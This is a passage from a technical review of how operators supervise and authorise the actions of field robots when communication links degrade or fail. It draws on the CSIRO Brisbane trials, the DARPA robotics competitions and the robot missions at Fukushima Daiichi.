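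Robinson and colleagues ran twelve 30-minute missions over three days at an outdoor site in Brisbane. Each day had a new course with 16 objects, including ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor. Two operators each ran every course twice, usually with two tracked vehicles and one Spot. In the first run, the operator could drive the robots, give them waypoints or change the areas they searched. In the second, the robots chose where to go, and the operator could only confirm or reject the objects they detected. Observers followed the robots in both runs and could stop any that were about to cause damage.

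When operators could intervene, the teams found 90 of 96 objects, compared with 81 in the matched missions where operators could not. They also covered about 11 per cent more ground (17,714 square metres against 15,937) and made their first detection after an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds instead of 3 minutes 2 seconds.

| Pair of missions | Operator free to intervene | Robots left alone |
|---|---|---|
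| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |

The last column adds up to 79, not 81. The published total seems to include two objects that the operator classified after the 30 minutes ended, although the paper states these did not count.

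Most of the gap between runs with and without intervention comes from one pair. On the second course, an added obstacle left only a narrow way through, and the robots made little progress beyond it on their own, while in the matching run the operator got them past it. One operator thought driving a robot briefly past a chair, or giving it a couple of waypoints, would have been enough to start it exploring again. Excluding this pair, the totals are 76 out of 80 with intervention and 72 without. Three of the six pairs were ties and the other three favoured the operator. If intervention made no difference, those three would still all favour the same condition one time in four.

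Most of the benefit of having an operator therefore came in a few moments. A short outage might have no effect during routine searching but could lose the mission half its objects if it happened at the narrow gap. This supports setting the loss-of-link behaviour separately for each stage.

### What the operators added and what it cost

Operators were slower to deal with incoming reports when they could command the robots. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not command them. They then took 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it for scoring, compared with 31 seconds. They also rated mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher. If an operator must both drive robots and approve their requests, the requests may have to wait even when the link is working perfectly.

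However, the intervention run always came first on each course. By the second run, the operator had seen the layout and objects, which could have made the detections easier to recognise and may explain some of the faster reviewing. Robinson and colleagues could have separated the two effects by reversing the order for half of the pairs.

The fixed order is less likely to have helped the robots find objects in the second run, since the operator could not direct them. But the reporting rules did affect the scores. With full control, an operator could correct the location or identity of a detected object, whereas in the other condition the operator could only accept or reject the report. One operator said such a correction earned at least one point that the robots would not have scored. Some of the gap between the conditions therefore came from better reporting, not just from steering the robots.

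The study recorded too few safety events to support a firm conclusion. Robinson and colleagues counted two emergency stops with intervention and three without, which is as even as a split of five can be. They counted one of the three, a fall, as a safety event although nobody pressed the stop. They report one event per 563 minutes of robot time with intervention and one per 371 without, but these rates look about twice as favourable as they should be. Each condition had nineteen robot runs of 30 minutes, or 570 robot-minutes, which gives one event per 285 minutes with intervention and one per 190 without.

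Operators can also cause accidents. One of the two operators recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who distrusted the robots took control, rolled them over and damaged them. After watching the robots work alone, both operators said they would rely on them more. Each operator had about 100 missions' experience with the same system, and a less experienced operator might gain less from intervening or cause harm more often.

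Robinson and colleagues put teleoperation at 7.6 per cent of mission time in one part of the paper and 1.25 per cent in another, so it is unclear how often operators drove the robots directly. They consistently report that operators used directed autonomy for about 70 per cent of the time. The experiment compares directed autonomy with full autonomy. No condition required the robots to ask permission before each consequential step, so the results bear on staged authorisation only indirectly.

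The robots also had a communication link. Robinson and colleagues placed the relays on the course in advance because the robots needed an operator's instruction to drop them. Detections still reached the control station, and a person removed the frequent false alarms. The robots could also share maps and unfinished tasks. The runs without intervention therefore approximate a loss of command in which everything else keeps working. In a total outage, the operator would receive no detections until a robot came back into range, and robots that had lost contact with each other might search the same ground twice.

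### Who should start a change of control

An operator who can either drive a robot or let it drive itself must judge when to switch. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) distinguishes human initiative, in which only the operator can make the switch, from mixed initiative, in which either the operator or the robot's software can. The software in that study learned from operators' choices in earlier trials when to switch.

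In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin compared human initiative and mixed initiative with robot initiative, in which only the software could switch the level of autonomy. People did better on the main task and finished a secondary task faster under mixed and robot initiative than under human initiative. Operators had no say in the switching under robot initiative, so its better results indicate that the software's switching decisions were at least as good as the operators' in this experiment.

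The robot spent close to half its time in autonomy under each of the three arrangements, with no significant difference between them, so the advantage did not come from giving it more of the work. Operators also switched about as often under mixed initiative as under human initiative. The timing of the switches may have mattered more than their number, and operators who left the switching to the software had one less thing to think about.

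Letting the robot initiate a change of control is attractive on a poor link because it can take over without waiting for a command. Handing control to a human is harder, because a robot that decides it needs a human driver can only stop and wait if nobody can reach it. Software that learns from operators' choices on a good link may learn to ask for help in the places where help is unavailable. A designer would have to include the state of the link in the switching rule and test the robot's third option of stopping or withdrawing.

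Control can also be blended instead of switched. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) had each participant try both methods on a telepresence robot, which they operated through a headset with a one-second delay on their controls. The researchers expected blended control to be less demanding, but workload, completion time and the radiation that the robot accumulated were similar for both methods. In an earlier study, participants who preferred switching said this was mainly because of the control they felt they had over the robot. When performance is similar, such preferences may reasonably decide the choice, but switching has a practical advantage on an unreliable link. It leaves a clear record of who was in control when the link failed, whereas a blended command has two sources, one of which may be lost.

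### Consent, veto and the operator's attention

Direct comparisons of approval by consent and approval unless vetoed would be the most useful evidence for staged authorisation. The best-known work comes from aviation, and much of it concerns what pilots prefer. In *Automation management strategies* (2000), Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent and management by exception, which broadly correspond to these two forms of approval. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it kept them in control.

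Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, when their workload was high or when the task mattered less. A degraded link tends to create time pressure and high workload. An operator waiting for slow pictures from several robots may want to approve fewer steps, even if the next one is an irreversible cut. The task's importance is a better basis for relaxing the rule, because it depends on the consequences of the step and not on how busy the operator is.

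Of these pilots, 78 per cent reported that automation had surprised them at some time. Many also found it too easy or too difficult to override, and some reported both problems. A veto protects the operator only if they notice what the machine is about to do and can stop it quickly.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios to study when and why consent fails. They examined how the type of conflict, time pressure and display design affected the pilots' ability to make informed decisions about what the automation proposed to do. The same three factors are present when an operator approves a robot's cut. The operator may easily spot a blade line drawn on the wrong pipe but miss that a line on the right pipe ignores its weight. If the robot needs an answer before its battery runs low, the operator has less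 time to notice either error.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) conducted a meta-analysis of experiments on how people perform with different degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance, but it reduced people's awareness of the situation and worsened their performance when the automation failed. These harms appeared most likely when the automation selected actions rather than only analysing information.

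A robot that proposes cut lines has crossed that boundary, even if it never starts the blade without approval. An operator who has accepted 50 good proposals may look less carefully at the next one. This problem is separate from link failure, but an outage could make it worse because the operator may have little information afterwards except the robot's own report. As a precaution, the operator could be asked to mark the correct pipe before seeing the robot's proposal. This takes some time but keeps the proposal from influencing the operator's first judgement.

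### Short sessions, steady delays and no real danger

Experiments that impose a delay give good evidence about its effects, because when the same person does the same task with and without the delay, differences in skill between people cannot explain the result. Black also varied the order of the tasks, which reduced the effect of practice and boredom. The delay is therefore the most likely reason that his students took ten times as long. Robinson and colleagues also used the same operators and courses in both conditions, but they kept the order fixed, so practice or boredom could have affected their results. Olson and Sarter's survey cannot show what would happen if an airline changed from consent to exception, because the pilots reported only preferences and past experiences.

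Experimenters often choose delays unlike those at a working site. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (2025) describes four studies of displays that help remote drivers by predicting the vehicle's position. Three used a fixed delay of 500 or 700 milliseconds, chosen to be demanding. The fourth took its delays from trials on a real mobile network, where they varied between 70 and 150 milliseconds. A fixed delay also lets the operator learn exactly how long to wait, whereas delays on the United States Army test bed that inspired one of the fixed values ranged from 200 milliseconds to more than a second.

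Fatigue is missing from these experiments partly by design. In preliminary trials, Black found that it was the most troublesome effect of long, complicated tasks under delay, so he chose simpler tasks for the experiment. His students eventually completed each session in less than half an hour. The missions in Brisbane lasted 30 minutes. A person approving cuts for a whole shift would work in the conditions that Black had to exclude, and their last approvals might be much less accurate than their first.

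Danger is harder to reproduce. In Brisbane, one operator said he worried less about the robots because safety observers were watching them. Nobody stands beside a robot in a highly radioactive room, and a robot that falls there may block the only route for the next one. Operators who know this might intervene earlier, or refuse steps they would approve on a test course.

The largest gap in the evidence on staged authorisation is long outages. Chen and colleagues delayed commands by at most half a second, Black delayed pictures by 3.5 seconds, and Robinson and colleagues kept the detections coming throughout. A direct test would cut the link in both directions for 20 minutes or an hour at an unannounced point in the job. Some robots would hold, some would withdraw and some would finish the approved step. When the link returned, the experimenters would measure how long the operator took to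 understand the scene and how often they approved a step that was no longer safe.

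## Robot competitions with deliberately degraded links

DARPA, a research agency of the United States Department of Defense, ran two competitions that came closer to the conditions of a disaster site than most laboratory experiments do. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which ended in June 2015, operators worked through a very slow link with occasional fast bursts. In the Subterranean Challenge, which ended in September 2021, a single supervisor managed several robots that were often out of contact in tunnels and caves. The scores from both contests are a poor guide to what current robots can do, but the contests remain useful because several teams published detailed accounts of how their operators and robots coped when contact was poor.

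### Eight tasks on a narrow link

At the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals, 23 teams each had an hour to take a robot through eight tasks, with one run on each of two days. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, 2017) lists the tasks as driving a vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall, a surprise task with a plug or a switch, getting past rubble, and climbing stairs. Three teams completed all eight. The Robot Report gives their times as 44 minutes 28 seconds for KAIST, a South Korean university, 50 minutes 26 seconds for IHMC, a research institute in Florida, and 55 minutes 15 seconds for Tartan Rescue, from Carnegie Mellon University.

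DARPA restricted the link once a robot had opened the door and gone inside. According to Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge*, operators then had a constant connection of 9,600 bits per second. A faster channel opened for only one second at a time, at random moments about every 30 seconds. The operators sat in a garage on the other side of the fairgrounds and could not see the video feed of the event.

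Sending a camera picture over the slow channel could take more than 30 seconds, so an operator who wanted a clear view usually had to wait for the next burst. Teams had an hour for eight tasks, an average of seven and a half minutes each, or about 15 bursts. A team that needed a new picture after every small movement would have used those up quickly.

Krotkov and colleagues write that DARPA degraded the channel to encourage supervised autonomy. The Robot Report adds that the agency wanted to see how people and robots could work together in a disaster like the one at Fukushima. The restrictions had been milder at the Trials in December 2013. Communications of the ACM reports that the link there fell to 100 kilobits per second with a half-second delay, and that the better half of the teams still made substantial progress. The constant channel at the Finals had about a tenth of that bandwidth.

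### How operators and robots shared the tasks

In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues give the most detailed account of how operators and robots divided the work. They asked teams to report voluntarily how much autonomy they had used and what had gone wrong, and compared the answers with videos of the event. No robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, even within a single task.

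In the valve task, for example, the operator typically marked the valve on a camera image or 3D scan. Many teams' software then refined the valve's position and measured its size. The robot planned how to walk there and kept its balance, but the operator could correct the plan and, on most legged robots, move individual footsteps. If everything went well, the operator usually only had to mark the valve.

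This is close to staged authorisation, but the teams differed in how much they relied on the operator.

| Team | Place | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| KAIST | 1st | Custom software designed for low bandwidth |
| IHMC | 2nd | A "sliding scale of autonomy" that could change during the work |
| Tartan Rescue | 3rd | More alternative plans for each task than other teams had |
| TRACLabs | 9th | Operator involved as much as possible |
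| TROOPER | 18th | Operator stated a goal; software arranged the subtasks |

The descriptions of KAIST and IHMC come from an article in The Robot Report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Why So Many Robots Struggled With the DARPA Challenge*. TROOPER came closest to treating the robot's actions as approved unless the operator vetoed them. Lockheed Martin's *Trusted Remote Operation of Proximate Emergency Robots (TROOPER)* (2015) explains that the operator named a goal, the software assembled a chain of subtasks, and the operator could step in at any stage. If a subtask failed, the software made a new chain. TRACLabs instead kept the operator in the loop wherever it could.

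The ranking does not show which approach was better. IHMC, TRACLabs and TROOPER all used Atlas humanoid robots, yet finished 2nd, 9th and 18th. Lockheed Martin blames TROOPER's result on weak underlying controls and time lost in the driving task, neither of which has much to do with who approved which of the robot's actions. After the contest, IHMC worked on more reliable walking and greater task autonomy.

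Operators also wanted to switch quickly between levels of control. Atkeson and colleagues list five, from lowest to highest: moving single joints, placing a hand, choosing a grasp or footstep, setting a task's speed, and selecting the task. The lower levels work less well over a slow link because they need more frequent pictures. A 2017 Air Force Research Laboratory report describes software for controlling an Atlas robot remotely over severely restricted links, which relied heavily on abstract commands and compressed sensor data.

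### Operator errors and a robot that stopped itself

All of the top six teams reported a major operator error that led to a fall, a failed task, a reset or a long delay. Atkeson and colleagues tested whether robots fell because they moved too fast. They found no robot that moved fast enough to lose control, but the reports indicated that hurrying caused problems for the operators.

Two teams with ties to Carnegie Mellon differed on whether to aim for speed. Tartan Rescue's operators tried to be fast, and their robot, CHIMP, fell and performed very differently in its two runs. WPI-CMU, a joint team with Worcester Polytechnic Institute, tried only to complete tasks and finished its first run with about 30 seconds to spare. Its two-legged Atlas robot performed much the same on both days and did not fall.

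The comparison is weak because the robots differed so much and because Atkeson and colleagues were part of the WPI-CMU team. But Ackerman and Guizzo, in *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, also describe WPI-CMU's robot as the only top scorer that neither fell nor needed a restart.

WPI-CMU's robot could also detect when it was losing its balance. Its software predicted falls from the robot's motion and the estimated forces between the robot and its surroundings. Warnings based only on the position of the robot's centre of mass usually came too late, because they did not take speed into account. When the robot nearly pushed itself over during a drilling task, the software froze it, and an operator then moved its weight back over its feet. Atkeson and colleagues report that stopping alone gave the operator enough time to step in, and that the detector prevented several falls during practice and in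 the contest.

This is a form of hold, but the robot's own condition triggered it, not the state of the link. A pipe-cutting robot could similarly stop its blade when the blade started to bind. Stopping does not complete the recovery in either case. The operator had to do that for Atlas, so a robot without a link would have to do it alone, for example by backing the blade out.

Atkeson and colleagues concluded that improving how people and robots work together would be the cheapest way to improve performance. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) studied this separately in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*. Atkeson and colleagues suggested that the best interface might be "a large green go button and a much larger red STOP button". Such an interface would reduce slips made in a hurry, but not approvals based on incomplete information.

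### Outages that nobody had planned

Because the slow channel was always available, an operator could in principle send a short approval or a stop command at any time. The rules therefore tested a degraded link rather than link loss. The Finals' most relevant evidence on link loss comes from faults in DARPA's own communications.

On the second day, WPI-CMU lost contact for at least six minutes while its robot stood in front of the stairs, where DARPA had scheduled full communications. The robot was not damaged, but the clock kept running and the team lost a tenth of its hour. Atkeson and colleagues write that they could easily have programmed the robot to start a behaviour by itself if the link failed unexpectedly, but had not done so.

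As Atkeson and colleagues understand it, Tartan Rescue also lost contact during several tasks, including the drive. CHIMP crashed the car. They believe the robot could easily have stopped the car by itself, or even driven the whole course. Losing the link only delayed a standing robot but left a moving car without a driver. These are two anecdotes, one second-hand, but they support setting a robot's loss-of-link behaviour separately for each phase, even where the link is expected to be good.

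### One supervisor for several robots underground

In the Subterranean Challenge, losing contact was a normal part of the mission. Teams sent robots into an underground course in Kentucky that combined tunnels, urban structures and caves. They had an hour to find 40 objects, such as backpacks, mobile phones and mannequins representing survivors. A team earned a point each time it reported an object's type correctly and its position to within five metres. Only one person per team, the Human Supervisor, could communicate with the robots on the course.

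Eight teams brought physical robots to the final. CERBERUS, an international group of universities and companies, tied at 23 points with CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency. CERBERUS won because it had scored its last point earlier. MARBLE, from the University of Colorado, came third with 18. The CSIRO team later ran the Brisbane experiment that compared missions with and without an operator's commands.

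The supervisor's job was mostly to assign areas and tasks. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), which describes CSIRO's entry in the earlier rounds, mentions the supervisor confirming detections, deciding when to launch a drone and giving some regions priority. CSIRO's robots then divided the work among themselves. A robot that travelled back to deliver its own data could also deliver a teammate's, so the supervisor could learn what an unreachable robot had found.

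### Turning back at once or after a set time

*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes two alternative rules for the team's robots when they lost contact. Under the first, a robot retraced its path until it reconnected. Under the second, it could explore out of contact for a period set by the supervisor, then had to return.

In the final, these budgets ranged from 5 to 13 minutes and covered only exploration. The team allowed the same time again for the return, so a robot could be away for 10 to 26 minutes. The supervisor approved the period without contact in advance, along with the area to explore and a limit on how long the silence should last, which differs from letting a robot continue its mission whenever the link fails. A robot that did not return on time had probably met a problem.

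Tranzatto and colleagues believe that short, frequent trips worked better than long missions would have, because the supervisor could review what each robot had found and give it a new task, but they did not test long missions. The two practice runs offer a rough comparison of two rules about staying in contact. On the first day, the supervisor let one robot explore beyond contact, and the team scored 7 points. On the second, every robot had to stay in range, and the team explored less ground and scored 6. The one-point difference means little, because DARPA changed the course between the runs and the team changed its software.

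The team's reasons for changing its settings show that the value of exploring out of contact depends on the consequences of losing a robot. On the first day, the robot allowed to leave contact caught a foot in a railway track and shut down. On the second day, the team kept its robots in range because it wanted them all available for the final. It then went back to the first day's settings for the final, citing confidence in its robots, although it also no longer had to save them for a later run.

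The final also exposed a flaw in automatic retreat. An obstacle that moved during the run blocked a robot called ANYmal 1 on its way to a new area. After a period without progress, the robot automatically started to retrace its path, but the obstacle blocked that way too. Only the supervisor could cancel the retreat, and that part of the course had no connection. The supervisor did not realise that the robot still worked, and it stayed there for the rest of the run.

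A second robot, ANYmal 4, got stuck in much the same way but within communication range, so the supervisor was able to cancel its retreat and send it to explore somewhere else. The comparison suggests that ANYmal 1 stayed stuck because it had lost its link. A robot should be able to give up a failing loss-of-link behaviour without a person's permission. ANYmal 1 could have stopped retracing after a set time and looked for another route, or at least parked where it would not block one.

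### When the supervisor took over

*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes when MARBLE's robots returned. A robot out of contact headed back once it had three unreported objects, or after five minutes of exploring with at least one. An object whose picture had not reached the supervisor counted as unreported. A robot that had found nothing could keep exploring. MARBLE therefore limited how long a find could wait for a person's decision, whereas CERBERUS limited how long its robots could be away.

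Apart from launching the robots, MARBLE's supervisor drove them directly only five times in the final.

| Purpose | Time spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a narrow cave passage | 4 min 0 s | Succeeded; led to 2 points |
| Cross a foggy tunnel | 9 min 58 s | Succeeded; led to 6 points |
| Keep a robot from leaving the course | 24 s | Succeeded; no points |
| Walk down stairs | 3 min 20 s | Failed because the link was intermittent |
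| Keep a robot from leaving the course | 21 s | Succeeded; no points |

The points in this table follow the text of Biggie and colleagues, who repeatedly credit the foggy tunnel with six points. Their own table swaps the figures for the first two interventions.

The five interventions took 18 minutes, or 30 per cent of the hour. Two of them led to 8 of the team's 18 points. As in the later Brisbane experiment, most of the benefit came at a few places the robots could not get past alone. The fog crossing needed almost ten minutes of continuous driving, so a link that dropped out every minute would probably have ruined it.

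On the stairs, the link did drop out, and the supervisor spent over three minutes without getting a result. CERBERUS had solved a similar problem in practice with much less communication. Its robot could not see the bottom of a long staircase, so it would not plan a way down. The supervisor sent a single destination at the bottom, and the robot walked there by itself. The two robots had different walking abilities, so the comparison is not exact. It still suggests preparing the parts of a task where a robot is likely to need help so that one short message is enough.

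MARBLE's robots also passed six objects that their software failed to report. Three were in places without a connection. Information about the other three reached the supervisor, who was too busy to notice the objects.

### A human check on every detection

Teams in the final could submit at most 45 reports for the 40 objects, according to Tranzatto and colleagues and Robinson and colleagues. Biggie and colleagues give the limit as 40, but CERBERUS used 45. Teams had too few reports to submit every detection their robots made, so CSIRO required its operator to review each one first by comparing the picture of the object with its location on the map.

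The check also let CSIRO make its detectors very sensitive, so they missed fewer objects but raised many false alarms. To avoid overwhelming the operator, the robots tracked objects across repeated sightings and sent far fewer candidates to the base station.

This applies approval by consent to one scarce and irreversible resource. Only the report needed approval, so a robot could enter a room or photograph a backpack without it. If the link failed, the robot could keep working while its detections waited for approval. The pipe-cutting robot could use the same arrangement for its survey, but not for the cut, because its next steps depend on whether the cut is approved.

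Approval can become the slowest part of the work. CERBERUS set its gas detector to respond at half the concentration DARPA specified, so that robots would detect gas from further away. Between minutes 10 and 15 of the final, one robot sent 30 gas reports. The reports queued in order of arrival, and the supervisor had to work through them while managing the other robots. The team scored no points between minutes 15 and 33. Partly for lack of time, the supervisor placed only three of the eight available radio relays, although more relays would have brought reports in sooner.

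Human approval did not make the reports very accurate either. CERBERUS scored with 23 of its 45 reports, and MARBLE with 18 of 34. Eleven of MARBLE's 16 failures were real objects reported more than five metres from their true position. A supervisor can recognise that a supposed backpack is a rock, but has little chance of spotting an error in the robot's map. Some failures were less serious than they look because DARPA announced each result at once and teams could try again with a corrected position, whereas an operator who approves a cut through the wrong pipe cannot undo it.

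### Contest conditions and working sites

The contests involved many independent teams, complete robots and realistic link failures, which the controlled experiments mostly lacked. But the teams knew a lot about the tasks in advance. In the Robotics Challenge, they practised on copies of the course, and most had only one plan for each task. Even so, KAIST reported trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. In the Subterranean Challenge, the organisers kept the layout secret and changed it between runs, but teams still knew which kinds of object to train their detectors on.

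Both contests also discouraged waiting. Teams had an hour, so an operator who studied a proposal for an extra minute lost time for earning points. That pressure probably contributed to the operator errors in 2015. A crew dismantling a reactor can often take a day to discuss a cut, so its operators may make fewer hurried mistakes. The crew also has more reason to let a robot wait when the link fails.

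Stranding a robot, by contrast, had minor consequences. In 2015, people had to rescue many of the robots. Atkeson and colleagues judged that, of the teams that attempted every task, only Tartan Rescue and their own would have been useful, or perhaps even survived, in a real disaster over the two days. In 2021, a safety pilot had to land a CERBERUS drone that had started to explore the staging area instead of the course. Contest teams could therefore take risks with out-of-contact robots that would be unreasonable where nobody can enter to free a stuck one.

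Most accounts come from the teams themselves, and teams that do well have more reason to publish. MARBLE's results are also weaker evidence about outages than the setting suggests, because its robots had a connection over most of the area they explored. The link was good enough for the team to add live pictures at the final, and five of its 18 points came from objects that the supervisor noticed in those pictures after the robots' software had missed them.

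The results on robot performance have dated fastest. In 2015, most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. In 2021, all four of CERBERUS's legged robots finished the final without a fall, although one of MARBLE's slipped on wet-looking rock and stayed down. Field trials with robots from 2025 or 2026 would probably record fewer falls and fewer missed objects than either contest. They would add most if they also recorded how many requests waited for the supervisor, how long each one waited, and what the robots did during unannounced outages.

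## Case reports from Fukushima Daiichi and other disaster sites

People could walk onto the competition courses to retrieve a stranded robot, but several robots at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan have had to stay where they stopped. An earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 knocked out the plant's power and cooling, and three of its reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has since relied on remotely operated machines to work where radiation keeps people out.

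Kawatsuma, Fukushima and Okada (2012) report in *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* that Japan had built robots for nuclear emergencies after a 1999 accident at a fuel-processing plant, but that these robots could not work when needed in 2011. Machines from the United States and Sweden surveyed the site and cleared rubble outdoors, while two Japanese robots, Quince and JAEA-3, explored inside the buildings. The main lessons that Kawatsuma and colleagues drew from the response included organisation and operating schemes.

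### Quince and its cable

Quince was a tracked rescue robot, with four smaller tracks that helped it climb stairs. *Emergency Response to the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants* (Nagatani, Kiribayashi and colleagues, 2013) reports that Quince's builders began preparing it by exposing its electronic parts to gamma rays. They found that ordinary commercial components would last more than 100 hours at the expected dose rate of 100 milligray per hour. On those figures, radiation was unlikely to end a mission of a few hours.

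The radio was a bigger problem. The builders could not test it in the damaged buildings, so they tested it at the Hamaoka nuclear plant, whose reactor buildings are similar. As they expected, it did not work reliably inside, so they added a communication cable. They also fitted a dosimeter and more cameras, and made the robot easier for new operators to drive on stairs. TEPCO staff practised with the robot in a laboratory before the builders delivered it on 20 June 2011.

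Quince's first job, a few days later, was to lower a water gauge into the flooded basement of Unit 2. The attempt failed because the stair landing was narrower than expected. In July the robot sampled dust in Unit 2 and inspected pipework in Unit 3. On its sixth mission, on 20 October, it climbed to the top floor of Unit 2, but its cable failed on the way back and it was stranded on the third floor.

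At that moment, the operators lost both Quince's camera feed and control of the robot. The mission ended because they could no longer send commands, not because anyone decided to abandon it. Radiation had probably not disabled Quince's motors or computer, but the robot did not return on its own and was left two storeys above the exit.

More autonomy might have helped, though probably less than it seems. Repeating the operator's commands in reverse would have been risky because tracks slip on stairs, and small errors add up over several flights. The robot would have needed to track its position itself, detect the edge of each step, and release the cable, which could otherwise have held it back or caught in its tracks. A fall could have blocked the stairs for the next robot.

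It would have been less risky for Quince to respond to the lost link by staying where it was and switching on a short-range radio. The Hamaoka tests ruled out dependable radio throughout a reactor building, but not across a few metres of open floor. A second robot with its own cable could then have driven close enough to restore contact, and the operators could have guided Quince down the stairs themselves. Quince would have needed an onboard radio and enough battery power to wait for the second robot.

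### Two crawlers that got stuck

Later missions went inside the containment vessels, the steel structures around the reactors. Robots enter through narrow pipes, so they have to be small.

In April 2015, TEPCO sent a shape-changing crawler into Unit 1. It was long and thin while it passed through the pipe, then folded into a U to drive across a metal grating. It stopped after about three hours, roughly two-thirds of the way along its planned route. TEPCO concluded that a track had probably slipped into a gap in the grating, and decided to cut the cable and leave the robot behind. The operators could still communicate with the robot, but no command would free it.

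An automatic return would not have helped, because the robot could not move. Autonomy could have helped earlier if a sensor had measured the gap and stopped the track before it dropped in. The operators could see the floor only through the robot's own cameras, and a gap that is obvious from above can be hard to see from a few centimetres away.

Two robots had to stop work early in Unit 2 in February 2017. The first was there to clear a path with high-pressure water. Its camera picture darkened after about two hours, which TEPCO attributed to radiation, and the operators withdrew it while they could still see. A week later TEPCO sent in the Scorpion, a crawler that could raise a camera on its tail. One of its tracks stopped working before it reached the area below the reactor, and TEPCO cut its cable and abandoned it. Deposits on the rail may have jammed the track, but nobody could retrieve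 the robot to check.

The operators saved the cleaning robot because its fault developed slowly and they acted on the first signs. They had no such chance with the Scorpion. A program that compared the current in its two track motors might have warned them that one was working harder, but by then the robot may already have been stuck.

### Wrongly ordered pipes and a lost picture

To collect the first sample of melted fuel from Unit 2, TEPCO used a device like a telescopic fishing rod, which workers pushed into the vessel with a series of pipes. On 22 August 2024, before the device had entered the vessel, workers discovered that the pipes were in the wrong order, and TEPCO stopped the job. TEPCO had left the checks to its contractors, and none of its own staff had verified the order.

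Work resumed on 10 September. A week later the cameras at the tip of the device stopped sending pictures, and TEPCO halted the work again. It suspected that radiation had caused the failure. The operators could still have moved the device, but they could not have seen what it was gripping.

TEPCO replaced the cameras and checked its procedures again before the restart on 28 October (TEPCO, *2号機燃料デブリ試験的取り出し作業の再開について*, 2024). This time its own staff were present in the remote control room. The workers opened a valve at 9:08 a.m., joined the second pipe to the first, and finished the day with the tip about 90 centimetres beyond the vessel's entrance.

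The pipe mistake had delayed the work by 19 days and the camera problem by 41. A second attempt in April 2025 produced a sample of 0.187 grams, according to ANS's *TEPCO releases initial analysis of Fukushima-2 fuel debris sample* (2025). The Independent reported that the workers trained intensively on the order of the pipes before this attempt.

Autonomy in the device would not have prevented the pipe mistake, because people assembled the pipes by hand. An approval step could have, but only if the approver had looked at the pipes instead of taking a contractor's word. Without a camera picture, software could have withdrawn the device but would have had little basis for choosing a piece of debris.

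| Case | What failed | Who decided to stop | Could more autonomy have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quince, 2011 | Link: the cable | Nobody; contact ended | Perhaps, with a backup radio or a tested way down the stairs |
| Unit 1 crawler, 2015 | Mobility: probably a gap in the floor | TEPCO, after the robot stuck | Only before it reached the gap |
| Scorpion, 2017 | Mobility: one track, cause uncertain | TEPCO, after the track failed | Perhaps as an early warning |
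| Sampling device, August 2024 | Human preparation | TEPCO, before insertion | No |
| Sampling device, September 2024 | Video, probably through radiation damage | TEPCO, with the device still movable | For withdrawal, but hardly for sampling |

Only Quince was stranded because it lost contact with its operators. In three of the other four cases, the operators could still send commands, and in the fourth, the device had not yet gone in. A plan that covered only lost contact would not have prepared operators for most of these stoppages.

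### Asama's classification and countermeasures

Hajime Asama, a roboticist at the University of Tokyo, lists three direct factors and two others that cause such failures in his lecture *Remote Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi* (Asama, 2024). The last column of the table applies these factors to the cases above, which is an interpretation and not part of his lecture.

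| Factor | Asama's countermeasures | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: communication failure | Combine cable and radio; install radio equipment in the building | Quince |
| Direct: misoperation | Train operators; improve interfaces | Pipes in the wrong order |
| Direct: radiation damage | Hardened parts; mechanical systems without semiconductors; robust designs that keep some functions as parts fail | Cameras on the sampling device |
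| Other: prototypes instead of finished products | Assess the risks of failure; test | Every machine in the previous table |
| Other: unknown surroundings | Survey in advance; prepare for varied situations | Gap under the Unit 1 crawler |

The classification has no factor that directly covers a robot getting stuck, although getting stuck ended both crawler missions. A single stoppage can also involve several factors. The Unit 1 crawler met a gap because its surroundings were unknown, but the operators could still choose where to drive, and a wider track might have crossed the gap.

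Asama's two measures against communication failure are meant to keep the link working. This is a reasonable first priority, since a robot with a second link may never need to act alone. But a cable and a radio can both fail in the same collapsed corridor, and the measures do not cover what the robot should do then. A site would still need to specify a loss-of-link behaviour.

His team's work on cameras is an example of a system that keeps some functions as parts fail. Software combined the pictures from four wide-angle cameras on a robot into a view from above, which makes it easier to see how close the robot is to a wall. The researchers then placed four such cameras near a gamma source and let them fail one by one.

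| Order of failure | Time until failure | Dose absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera 1 | 23 minutes | 192.1 gray |
| Camera 2 | 54 minutes | 141.3 gray |
| Camera 4 | 82 minutes | 224.1 gray |
| Camera 3 | 94 minutes | 162.9 gray |

After each failure, the software built the view from the remaining cameras, so an operator would have lost the picture in stages over more than an hour, with time to bring the robot back. The dose at which a camera will fail is hard to predict. All four cameras were the same model, yet one survived 59 per cent more radiation than another. A rule for recalling the robot therefore needs either a fixed dose limit with a wide margin or a trigger at the first camera failure.

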